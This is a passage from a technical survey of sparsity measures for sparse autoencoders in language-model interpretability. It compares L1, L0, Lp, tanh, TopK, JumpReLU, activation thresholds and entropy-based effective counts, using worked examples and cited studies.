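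Under certain conditions L1 finds exactly the code that L0 would pick. Suppose all directions have length 1, and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that if some code reproduces $x$ exactly with fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active latents, then it is the sparsest such code and also the one with the smallest L1 norm. The guarantee is weak for dictionaries of the size used on language models. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, $\mu$ cannot be lower than about 0.015, however well one spaces the directions, so the theorem covers at most 33 active latents. If just two directions have an inner product of 0.5, it covers only one. This is a worst case, and with randomly chosen directions L1 usually succeeds far beyond the bound. But learned directions are not random, since related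 concepts tend to have similar ones. An SAE also doesn't solve the L1 problem for each token. Its encoder has to guess the code in a single step.

Outside these conditions, the less sparse code can have the lower L1 norm. Let $x$ be the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1. The code that uses those two latents has an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2. Suppose the dictionary also has three latents with directions of length 1 spread evenly around $x$, each about 26 degrees from it. An activation of about 0.52 on each also gives exactly $x$, with an L0 of 3 but an L1 norm of 1.57. L1 favours latents whose directions are close to that of $x$, even if the code needs more of them.

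### Shrinkage

L1 has a second side effect, which appears even with one latent and no rival codes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it, in their work on Gated SAEs, with a single latent that should reproduce the value 1. If the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 1 and the activation is $f$, the loss is

$$(1 - f)^2 + f$$

The slope, $-2(1 - f) + 1$, is zero at $f = 1/2$, where the loss is 0.75, compared with 1 for the perfect reconstruction $f = 1$. Training therefore settles on an activation half the right size. L0 is the same in both cases because the latent is active in both.

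For orthogonal directions, L1 lowers every activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that would otherwise be smaller than that. With $\lambda = 1$, the four entries of 4 in code P become 3.5. In code Q, the entry of 8 becomes 7.5 and the four entries of 0.1 become 0, so its L0 falls from 5 to 1. An L0 penalty with the same coefficient keeps an entry only if its square exceeds $\lambda$, so it would also remove Q's small entries, but it would leave the 4s and the 8 unchanged. Because L1 shrinks large activations too, the activations of an L1-trained SAE understate how strongly features are present, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out.

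Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in real dictionaries by finding the factor by which the reconstructions must be multiplied to minimise the squared error. They call the inverse of that factor $\gamma$. An unbiased dictionary has $\gamma = 1$, and the one-latent example has $\gamma = 1/2$. On a one-layer language model, $\gamma$ was below 1 for ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty and fell further as $\lambda$ rose. It was about 1 for their Gated design, which uses one set of values to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its size. The L1 penalty applies only to the first set.

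Scaling an L1 dictionary's activations back up is not enough to repair it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 dictionary and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. That removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated design, so most of the damage was in the directions themselves. This fits the example with five latents, where L1 changed which directions were worth using. Human raters, however, found no clear difference in interpretability between the two designs. They scored the Gated latents 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a confidence interval that reached down to zero.

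### The rescaling loophole

An SAE can also lower its L1 norm without becoming sparser or changing its output. Halving the encoder's weights and biases and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the L1 norm, and repeating this brings the norm arbitrarily close to zero. All the smooth penalties in this section can be lowered this way in their plain form, because they all shrink when activations do.

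There are three common ways to close it. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of each decoder direction at 1. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, note that this means resetting the lengths after every training step, which takes care because the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients. A second remedy, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, multiplies each activation by the length of its direction:

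$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2$$

If an activation halves and the length of its decoder direction doubles, their product stays the same. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this version of the penalty in the Gated design, they no longer needed to reinitialise dead latents during training. The third remedy adds a penalty on the size of the decoder's weights, which Lu and colleagues include in their general formula for an SAE.

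The loophole also causes problems when L1 is used to measure sparsity. P has an L1 norm of 16 and Q of 8.4, but if the directions in P's dictionary have length 2, P's entries are 2 instead of 4 and its norm is 8. P now looks sparser than Q, although the latents and reconstructions are the same. Comparing L1 norms therefore requires directions of equal length, or the weighted version. It also requires inputs on the same scale. Raw activation vectors can differ in size between layers by orders of magnitude, so *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, rescaled the inputs at each layer before training.

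Even when both conditions hold, a low L1 norm may reflect shrinkage. A dictionary that reconstructs every vector at half its proper length can have half the L1 norm of an accurate one with the same active latents. Because L1 adds up sizes, it can also be the same for many small activations as for a few large ones. For example, sixteen entries of 1 have the same L1 norm as the four entries of 4 in P.

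### Between L1 and L0

The Lp quasi-norms bridge the gap between the two measures. Their usual form as a penalty is the sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)^p, \qquad 0 < p < 1$$

Strictly, the quasi-norm is this sum raised to the power $1/p$. At $p = 1$ the sum is the L1 norm. As $p$ approaches 0, each positive entry raised to the power $p$ approaches 1 while zeros stay at zero, so the sum approaches L0. For codes P and Q, the sum is $4 \times 4^p$ and $8^p + 4 \times 0.1^p$, respectively.

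| $p$ | Code P | Code Q | Sparser code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8.4 | Q |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4.09 | Q |
| 0.2 | 5.28 | 4.04 | Q |
| 0.1 | 4.59 | 4.41 | Q |
| 0.05 | 4.29 | 4.67 | P |
| towards 0 | 4 | 5 | P |

The order reverses at a $p$ of about 0.083. Multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't move this crossing, because it multiplies both sums by the same factor. The crossing does depend on the size of the small entries. If they were 0.001 instead of 0.1, P would be the sparser code only below a $p$ of about 0.036. Over most of the range, Lp thus ranks the codes as a reader who discounts Q's small entries would, and it matches the L0 ranking only when $p$ is very small.

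As a penalty, an Lp sum with $p$ below 1 shrinks large activations less than L1 does. With a coefficient of 1, L1 reduces a latent that should be 4 to 3.5, while the square-root penalty ($p = 1/2$) reduces it only to 3.87. A latent that should be 1 drops to 0.5 under L1 and to 0.70 under the square-root penalty. The square-root penalty still sets small values exactly to zero, as L1 does. *Automatic Rank Allocation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same penalty in fine-tuning and relies on these zeros to decide which components to keep.

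With the square-root penalty, the problem is no longer convex. If the latent that should have the value 1 starts near zero, L1 lets training increase it immediately, because the loss falls from 1 at an activation of 0 to 0.91 at 0.1. Under the square-root penalty, the loss is 1 at 0, 1.13 at 0.1 and 0.93 at 0.70. A latent that starts below about 0.07 therefore falls to zero and stays there, even though the loss is lower at 0.70. Lu and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma, in which closer approximations to L0 have more false minima and looser ones such as L1 may miss the sparsest code.

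Other formulas replace the power with a curve that flattens out. The next table compares several, using constants from published experiments where available. The last two columns give the slope of each penalty at activations of 0.1 and 8, which is how strongly the penalty pushes one of Q's small entries and Q's large entry toward zero.

| Penalty on an activation $a$ | Code P | Code Q | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 8 |
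|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (L1) | 16 | 8.4 | 1 | 1 |
| $\sqrt{a}$ | 8 | 4.09 | 1.58 | 0.18 |
| $\log(1 + 10a)$ | 14.85 | 7.17 | 5 | 0.12 |
| $a/(a + 0.2)$ | 3.81 | 2.31 | 2.22 | 0.003 |
| $\tanh(4a)$ | 4.00 | 2.52 | 3.42 | 0 |
| 1 if $a > 0$ (L0) | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All the smooth formulas rank Q as sparser. The fourth and fifth come close to counting P's entries but count each of Q's small entries as only 0.33 and 0.38 of a latent, respectively. Their rankings depend on the constants. Replacing 0.2 with 0.01 in the fourth formula changes the scores to 3.99 for P and 4.64 for Q, which makes P the sparser code again.

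### The search for a better penalty in 2024

Researchers tried most of these curves within a few months. The square-root penalty, one of the first, gave lower error than L1 at the same L0 on the third layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, although the advantage reversed at an L0 of around 15. As the theory of shrinkage predicts, much of the gain was in the length of the reconstructions, and the median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43. Taking the square root twice ($p = 1/4$) worked less well than taking it once.

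Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported on a tanh penalty, which has the same slope as L1 for activations near zero and almost no slope for strong ones, so it should discourage weak activations without shrinking strong ones. The tanh dictionaries achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than the L1 dictionaries, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a larger number of latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Changing the penalty's two constants over a wide range did not help, nor did several changes to the design.

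Anthropic's researchers considered whether L1 had been doing something useful by penalising strong activations. In the simplest version of this explanation, frequent latents survive because tanh penalises them too little in total, so a strong enough penalty should remove them, but it did not. They set the tanh penalty aside without a settled explanation. The result counts against judging a penalty by mean L0 and reconstruction alone, since tanh did better than L1 on both.

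A third replacement for the L1 penalty, $a/(a + \epsilon)$ with $\epsilon = 0.2$, was tested on an early layer of GPT-2 small. Three of five dictionaries had both lower L0 and lower error than an existing L1 dictionary, and one of them had 6% lower L0 and 30% lower error. The loss included a second new term, which discouraged latents from firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. With the new penalty alone, at least half the latents died and the error was several times higher. Combining the second term with an ordinary L1 penalty gave about the same error as using both changes, but roughly twice the L0. The new penalty therefore improved sparsity, but only alongside the term that kept latents alive. One of the dictionaries had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 dictionary had none. Several of the seven appeared to track a token's position in the text.

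The most thorough trial was that of Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. Their method, p-annealing, deals with false minima by changing the penalty during training. It begins with $p = 1$, where the penalty is convex, and after 10,000 steps lowers $p$ steadily to 0.2. Lowering $p$ also changes the size of the sum. For code P it falls from 16 to 5.28, so a fixed $\lambda$ would weaken the penalty to a third of its strength. The method therefore adjusts $\lambda$ whenever $p$ changes, so that the total penalty on recent batches stays the same:

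$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}}\, \frac{\sum f^{\,p_{\text{old}}}}{\sum f^{\,p_{\text{new}}}}$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 dictionaries on a language model that predicts chess moves and as many on one for Othello. In board games, a researcher can list in advance what the model should represent, such as a knight on f3. To compute one of their scores, coverage, they found the latent that best detects each such property and averaged the results. On coverage and the usual measures, dictionaries trained with p-annealing consistently beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty. They matched Gated dictionaries on coverage and had similarly little shrinkage, although the Gated dictionaries sometimes preserved the model's predictions better. A Gated SAE needs about 50% more computation to train, whereas an SAE trained with p-annealing is an ordinary ReLU SAE when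 training ends.

Even so, the final $p$ of 0.2 is well above the point where Lp and L0 agree about P and Q. The method lowers a measure that still counts small entries less than large ones, and the researchers use L0 only to evaluate the result.

### Training on L0 directly

Two designs have since made smooth stand-ins unnecessary for most purposes. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than ReLU with L1, and that its lead grew with dictionary width. TopK also seems to leave fewer stray activations. When they described each latent by short patterns of tokens, the patterns for TopK latents predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of the tokens on which the latent fired as the patterns for ReLU latents did, at similar L0 and with only slightly more false alarms.

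JumpReLU keeps a penalty but applies it to L0 directly. Its thresholds can also remove false positives without shrinking the other activations. If a latent's values are low but positive on tokens where its feature is absent, an ordinary ReLU can remove them only by lowering its bias, which also reduces the activation on every token where the feature is present.

The obstacle was the missing gradient, and *Jumping Ahead* gets around it by averaging. On a single token, moving a threshold slightly nearly always changes nothing. Over many tokens, however, there are always some whose values lie just above it. If three tokens in a thousand do, a small rise in the threshold switches the latent off on those three and lowers mean L0 by 0.003. The average loss therefore has a slope even though the loss on each token is flat:

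$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's value before the cut-off, $\theta_i$ is its threshold, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of tokens whose value is at the threshold. The first term in the brackets is the reconstruction error that the SAE would add by switching the latent off on such a token, and $\lambda$ is the penalty it would avoid. If the error exceeds the penalty, training lowers the threshold. The method estimates the slope from tokens whose values fall within a narrow window around $\theta_i$. The L0 penalty affects only the thresholds, while the encoder and decoder are trained only to reconstruct, so training does not push them to make activations smaller.

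On Gemma 2 9B, at equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed more faithfully than the Gated design and at least as well as TopK. But JumpReLU and TopK both had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the Gated design, which still used L1. This resembles the problem with tanh and is a reason not to dismiss L1 as only an approximation to L0.

*D-Scope* (2026), a study of image-generating models, directly compares the three approaches. The figures below are for dictionaries trained on an early layer with no input preprocessing.

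| Penalty or design | Mean L0 | Variance left unexplained | Share of latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 92.7 | 0.78% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64.0 | 0.03% | 1.5% |
| JumpReLU | 51.0 | 0.07% | 0.3% |

The L1 dictionary is the worst by the usual standard, with the most active latents and by far the largest error. It also used the largest share of its latents, though all three dictionaries left nearly all of theirs unused.

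### Smooth penalties in recent training

Most large releases now fix L0 or train toward a stated value. *Gemma Scope 2* uses the squared-gap penalty with L0 targets from 10 to 150. McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on latents that fire too often, because the main penalty does not single them out.

L1 is now used mainly as a baseline and in smaller experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso still train L1 dictionaries for their synthetic benchmark, but a controller adjusts the L1 coefficient $\lambda$ during training until L0 reaches a chosen value. Brzozowski and Chung trained ReLU dictionaries with the length-weighted L1 penalty in 2026, and also tried p-annealing on Pythia-160M. Alone, p-annealing left about 27% of the latents dead. Almost none died when they combined it with their own method, which forces each latent's encoder and decoder weights to have an inner product of 1.

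L1 can also be combined with TopK. Jacquier and colleagues apply an L1 penalty only to the activations TopK is about to discard, so it cannot directly shrink the ones TopK keeps. The penalty improved monosemanticity, as already described, and made latents more specific to one kind of object. For the supervised image classifier at $k = 32$, the average share of a latent's images that came from its most common class rose from 24% to 38%.

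Tanh returned as well. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends a JumpReLU design whose sparsity penalty is not L0 but

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{D} \tanh\big(4\, f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert_2\big)$$

with the length of each direction included to close the rescaling loophole. The gradient now reaches all the weights and not only the thresholds, and $\lambda$ grows from zero over the whole of training. With directions of length 1, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38 to this sum, one of 0.5 adds 0.96, and anything much larger adds almost exactly 1. The constant 4 therefore works as a soft threshold, since it sets the size at which an activation begins to count as a whole latent.

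## Near-zero activations and the choice of threshold

Unlike the tanh penalty, L0 counts every positive activation in full, however small. This matters because ReLU dictionaries produce many tiny activations, and researchers disagree about whether they are meaningful.

### False positives

A latent's pre-activation is the value the encoder computes before applying $\sigma$. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) describes a toy latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. A ReLU lets every positive value through, so the latent also produces false positives, firing weakly on some tokens that lack its feature.

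Superposition makes near-zero activations hard to avoid, because each active feature shifts the pre-activations of latents that represent other features. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, the cosine between a feature's direction and that of its closest neighbour is about 0.15 on average, and active features typically have a size of 4 to 5. If an encoder simply measured the input along one feature's direction, the result would be about 0.7 or −0.7 when only the neighbour was present.

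The next table follows one latent over five tokens, of which only the first two contain its feature.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Times active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 8 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 | |
| ReLU | 8 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 4 |
| ReLU, bias lowered by 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Lowering the bias removes the false positives but makes the two correct activations too small. JumpReLU removes them and leaves the rest alone.

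Whether TopK keeps these values depends on the other latents. With $k = 50$, it keeps the 0.4 if fewer than 50 other latents have a higher value on that token, and it zeroes the 3 if at least 50 do. TopK therefore tends to admit small values on tokens where little else is active. In an extreme case from *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), a dictionary with $k = 4096$ had only about 2,971 active latents per token, presumably because no other pre-activations were positive. Its L0 was about 1,900 higher than that of a dictionary with $k = 1024$, but its reconstruction error was no lower.

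JumpReLU removes small values only if its thresholds are high enough. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) compares dictionaries of 24,576 latents on a model with 768 dimensions. The ReLU dictionary had an L0 of 531. JumpReLU dictionaries had an L0 of about 830 with a jump of 0.0001, and still between 729 and 739 with a jump of 0.001.

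Even a low rate of false positives greatly raises mean L0, because there are so many latents. If each of 16,384 latents has a false positive on 0.5% of tokens, mean L0 rises by about 82.

### Thresholded L0

The obvious remedy is to count only the entries that exceed some small value $\epsilon$:

$$L_0^{\epsilon}(f(x)) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > \epsilon]$$

This is the thresholded L0, which equals ordinary L0 when $\epsilon = 0$. For codes P (four entries of 4) and Q (one entry of 8 and four of 0.1), it gives the following counts.

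| $\epsilon$ | Code P | Code Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the count for Q drops from 5 to 1, and Q becomes the sparser code, as most readers would judge it. Any $\epsilon$ from 0.1 up to just below 4 gives the same result, but only because the codes have no entries between those values.

Real activations often have no such gap. Dooms and Gauderis sampled 128,000 activations of one latent in a bilinear autoencoder they had trained without a sparsity penalty. The latent responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". Nearly all its activations are non-zero, but 99% of them are smaller than 0.00002. The latent therefore fires on nearly every token by a plain count, but on only about 1% of tokens if $\epsilon$ is 0.00002. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ give results in between. Hurley and Rickard call plain L0 "completely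 inappropriate" for noisy data, but they also consider it undesirable that the thresholded version depends so heavily on $\epsilon$.

The L0 of a JumpReLU dictionary is already a thresholded L0, with each latent's learned threshold $\theta_i$ as its $\epsilon$. A larger penalty $\lambda$ raises these thresholds but doesn't change which tokens the features are present on.

### Putting activations on a common scale

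The effect of a given $\epsilon$ depends on the scale of the activations, so the rescaling loophole applies here too. If P's activations shrink from 4 to 0.4 and its decoder directions become ten times as long, the reconstruction is the same, but the count at $\epsilon = 0.5$ falls from 4 to 0. Comparing $\epsilon$ with $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert_2$, the length of the vector that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction, prevents this. The same weighting closes the loophole for the L1 penalty.

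The inputs also need a common scale, as they do when comparing L1 norms. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* reports that latents' activations tend to be larger where the model's own activation vectors are longer, and proposes a normalisation that weakens this link. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rescale each vector of $n$ numbers to a length of $\sqrt{n}$. With 4,096 numbers per token, the length is 64, and a contribution of 0.5 is 0.8% of it. In the layer of Pythia-160M that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imitate with their synthetic data, activation vectors have a length of about 28, so the same contribution would be 1.8%. Stating $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the typical input length is therefore clearer.

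### Global, per-latent and energy-based cut-offs

A global cut-off applies one $\epsilon$ to every latent. BatchTopK dictionaries are often given one after training, because selecting the largest values across a batch would make a token's code depend on the other tokens in the batch. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) replaces the selection with a fixed threshold for this reason. For its dictionaries with $k = 32$, the threshold was about 0.785 on a model trained in the standard way and 0.741 on one trained adversarially. For each model, it varied by no more than 0.004 between training runs. These dictionaries cannot produce entries like Q's 0.1.

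A per-latent cut-off accounts for some latents having much larger activations than others. SAEBench uses one when it scores how well a language model can explain a latent. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a token counts as active only if its activation exceeds 1% of the largest value in the latent's top examples. An activation of 0.1 is active for a latent that peaks at 8, where the cut-off is 0.08, but not for one that peaks at 20, where it is 0.2. The weakness of this rule is that the cut-off depends on an extreme value, so a larger sample of text can raise the maximum and lower the count. Also, a latent that responds only to noise, with a maximum of 0.05, has a cut-off of 0.0005 and still counts as active on most of the tokens where it fires.

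An energy-based cut-off needs neither a unit nor a maximum. It counts the smallest set of latents that together hold a share $q$ of the code's energy:

$$K_q(c) = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_{[j]}^2 \ge q \sum_{j=1}^{D} c_j^2\Big\}$$

where $c_{[1]}, c_{[2]}, \dots$ are the entries from largest to smallest. This turns into a number the intuition from which Hurley and Rickard start, that in a sparse code a few entries hold most of the energy. With $q = 99\%$, P scores 4 and Q scores 1.

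However, the share $q$ is as arbitrary as $\epsilon$, and a long tail makes the score very sensitive to $q$. The code with one entry of 8 and 400 entries of 0.1 scores 1 at 90%, 61 at 95% and 333 at 99%. Energy is also an unreliable measure of a latent's contribution unless the decoder directions are perpendicular. If they are, the 400 small entries together add a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction. If the directions of those entries were all nearly the same, they would add a vector of length close to 40, five times as long as the largest entry's contribution.

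Massive activations, which are values far larger than the rest of the activation vector, cause a further problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations along a single direction. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. On tokens where one direction dominates, a 99% energy cut-off could keep only the latents that reconstruct it and discard all those that describe the content of the text. Delisle and Tan remove the direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Removing it before measuring energy would also protect the cut-off.

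### Removing the smallest activations

The researchers who tried the square-root penalty on Pythia-70M in 2024 also deleted the smallest activations of trained dictionaries to see what they contribute. They had noticed that when 20 latents are active on a token, roughly the five strongest make sense and the other 15 make less and less sense. One latent fired strongly on apostrophes, but weakly on some related tokens and a huge number of unrelated ones.

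They compared four ways of choosing which activations to delete. A single global threshold worked best, although they had expected that latents might need separate thresholds because some are on average ten times as active as others. The global threshold halved L0 and raised the language model's cross-entropy by about 0.08 when the model ran on the reconstructions. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a rise of 0.08 means this probability falls by about 8% on a typical token. Dictionaries with other starting values of L0 behaved similarly.

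Halving L0 increased the errors only slightly, but the deleted activations still seem to have carried information that the language model uses, because the cross-entropy rose along with the squared error. An SAE learns to reproduce everything in the activation vector, including any noise that doesn't affect the language model's output. If the small activations had encoded only such noise, deleting them would have increased the squared error without changing the cross-entropy.

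This argument has a gap, because almost any disturbance of a model's activations makes its predictions somewhat worse. A control that moved the reconstructions equally far in random directions would show how much of the 0.08 is due to disturbance alone. The experiment also covers only one layer of a very small model, and it uses L1-trained dictionaries, whose remaining activations were already too small.

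### What weak activations mean

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends a minimum activation threshold when evaluating latents. A latent's activation tends to be larger when the input aligns more closely with its encoder direction, so the paper argues that a small value probably means the latent has detected nothing. Gao and colleagues likewise say TopK's latents are clearer because it sets small activations to zero.

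Yet people can often recognise what a latent stands for from its weak activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength. A person or language model saw four texts from one group and a fifth on which the latent did not fire, and had to find the odd one out. People succeeded 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest groups, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest group than for the weakest, but even for the weakest it was well above chance, and for the most interpretable latents it stayed above 75%.

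That evidence applies less directly to ReLU dictionaries, because Paulo and Belrose used TopK dictionaries with $k = 32$, which had already removed most near-zero values. Their weakest group contains the weakest of the remaining activations, so it would exclude most of the false positives in the toy picture.

Some weak activations may also look like noise only because the explanation of the latent is too narrow to cover them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tested explanations on all ten strength groups and found that they missed more of a latent's activations as these became weaker. The increase was steeper for explanations based only on the strongest examples.

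In a more drastic test, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025, *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*) removed the difference between weak and strong activations by forcing every activation to be 0 or 1. They were motivated by latents like one that fired inside Python documentation strings at its top seven strength levels but in all sorts of other text below that. Most of their dictionaries were transcoders, which work like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. On average the binary latents were easier to interpret, though reconstruction was worse. But some of them fired extremely often, one on more than half of all tokens, and these were hard to interpret. No latent in the ordinary version fired on more than 10% of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the interpretability scores by firing frequency, the binary latents' advantage disappeared on the smaller of two models,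 though it remained in a single run on the larger one. They suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into the very frequent latents. If so, the weak activations carried information that a threshold would discard.

Activation strength also seems to carry meaning above the threshold. Paulo and Belrose ran a second test in which the latent fired in all five texts, but at a different strength in one. When four texts came from the strongest group and one from the weakest, a language model found the odd one out 51% of the time. They conclude that most latents are not both binary and tied to a single meaning. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) considers activation strength poorly understood and by default records only whether each latent is on or off, so its results depend on the threshold for counting a latent as on.

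The difference between an active and an inactive latent can be small. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined whether latents that had dropped out of the active set were being suppressed or had merely fallen short of the threshold. In its test on nouns, about 80% of these latents had pre-activations close to zero, and few had clearly negative ones.

### What papers and code count as active

Most current work counts every activation above zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this rule for their synthetic benchmark. The code for AI Safety Foundation's *L0 norm sparsity metric* counts every non-zero entry, with no tolerance, and averages over activation vectors. Chaudhry and colleagues count entries whose absolute value exceeds $\epsilon$, which they describe only as a small numerical constant. (Without an explicit $\epsilon$, the precision of the computer's arithmetic sets one, since values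 that are too small round to zero.)

These rules can give different counts for the same code. For a code with entries 8, 0.1, 0.0000001 and −3, the non-zero rule gives 4. The positive rule gives 3 because it leaves out −3. A threshold of 0.00001 on the absolute value also gives 3, but it leaves out 0.0000001. Negative activations occur in some newer designs. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets a latent take either sign and zeroes only values in a band around zero, which by default extends 0.001 to each side at the start of training.

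Smooth approximations of L0 used during training need a separate check. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) learns the shape of the cut-off function and steers L0 towards a target with a differentiable approximation. In one run, almost every latent became active on strongly negative pre-activations, even though the approximate count still matched the target. An added penalty now prevents this, but only an exact count after training would reveal such a failure.

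The definition of a dead latent varies too. A Kempner Institute library counts latents that never fire, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues count those that fire on fewer than one token in ten million. Chaudhry and colleagues count latents whose largest activation over 10,000 training steps does not exceed $\epsilon$, which includes latents with only tiny activations that the Kempner Institute's definition would leave out. Mean L0 also depends on which tokens are in the sample. *Jumping Ahead* excludes padding and start- and end-of-text markers when calculating it.

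The choice of counting rule makes little difference for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries with reasonably high thresholds, because few or no activations lie between zero and any plausible $\epsilon$. Reported L0 values for these designs are comparable if measured on similar text. For ReLU dictionaries and others without a hard cut-off, L0 may include many tiny activations. If a ReLU and a TopK dictionary both have an L0 of 32, the ReLU dictionary may be making meaningful use of far fewer than 32 latents, which may account for part of its higher error.

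Thresholding the ReLU dictionary's L0 makes the comparison fairer only if the threshold also applies to the reconstruction. Otherwise, the tiny activations still reduce the error but no longer count towards L0. In the Pythia-70M experiment, the halved L0 should be plotted against the higher cross-entropy after thresholding, since plotting it against the original cross-entropy would overstate the dictionary's performance.

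## Effective counts from entropy and concentration

An effective count gives small activations partial weight, whereas a threshold counts each activation as a whole latent or not at all. The effective count is the number of equally active latents whose activation would be as spread out as the code's. Code P, with four entries of 4, should score exactly 4. Code Q, with one entry of 8 and four of 0.1, should score slightly more than 1.

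Ecologists face the same problem when they count species. A wood with a thousand oaks and one tree from each of four other species contains five species, but it is far less diverse than a wood with five species in equal numbers. In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill grouped several measures of diversity into one family, the Hill numbers. Political scientists use one of them to calculate the effective number of parties in a parliament.

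### The Hill numbers

To apply the family to a code, first turn each activation into a share of the total and then combine the shares:

$$s_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}, \qquad N_q = \Big(\sum_{i:\, s_i > 0} s_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order $q$ controls how much the small shares matter. If $k$ latents are equally active, each has a share of $1/k$, the sum is $k^{1-q}$, and $N_q$ is $k$ at every order. On uneven codes the orders disagree, and three of them are well-known measures:

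- At $q = 0$, every positive share raised to the power 0 is 1, so the sum counts the active latents and $N_0$ is L0.
- At $q = 1$, the formula divides by zero, but $N_q$ has a limit. Its logarithm is $\ln(\sum s_i^q)/(1-q)$, and both parts of this fraction reach zero at $q = 1$. The ratio of their slopes there is $H = -\sum s_i \ln s_i$, the Shannon entropy of the shares, so $N_1 = e^H$.
- At $q = 2$, $N_2 = 1/\sum s_i^2 = (\lVert a \rVert_1 / \lVert a \rVert_2)^2$, the participation ratio.

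As $q$ grows without limit, $N_q$ approaches the L1 norm divided by the largest entry.

| Code | $N_0$ (L0) | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: four entries of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q: one entry of 8, four of 0.1 | 5 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| One entry of 8, 400 of 0.1 | 401 | 231 | 34 | 6 |

$N_q$ never rises with $q$, whatever the code. To see why, rewrite the definition as

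$$\frac{1}{N_q} = \Big(\sum_i s_i \cdot s_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(q-1)}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the shares, with each share weighted by itself. It is the harmonic mean at $q = 0$, the geometric mean at $q = 1$ and the arithmetic mean at $q = 2$. For code Q, these averages are 0.20, 0.77 and 0.91. Averages of this type never decrease as the exponent increases, so their reciprocals never increase.

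*Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2015) proposed the family as a measure of sparsity for signals whose entries are never exactly zero. The paper showed that rescaling the signal does not change the measure, and that moving activation from a stronger entry to a weaker one never lowers it. The measure therefore satisfies Scaling and, for orders above 0 and below infinity, Robin Hood. Like L0, it fails Cloning and Babies, the two requirements that seemed doubtful for latents.

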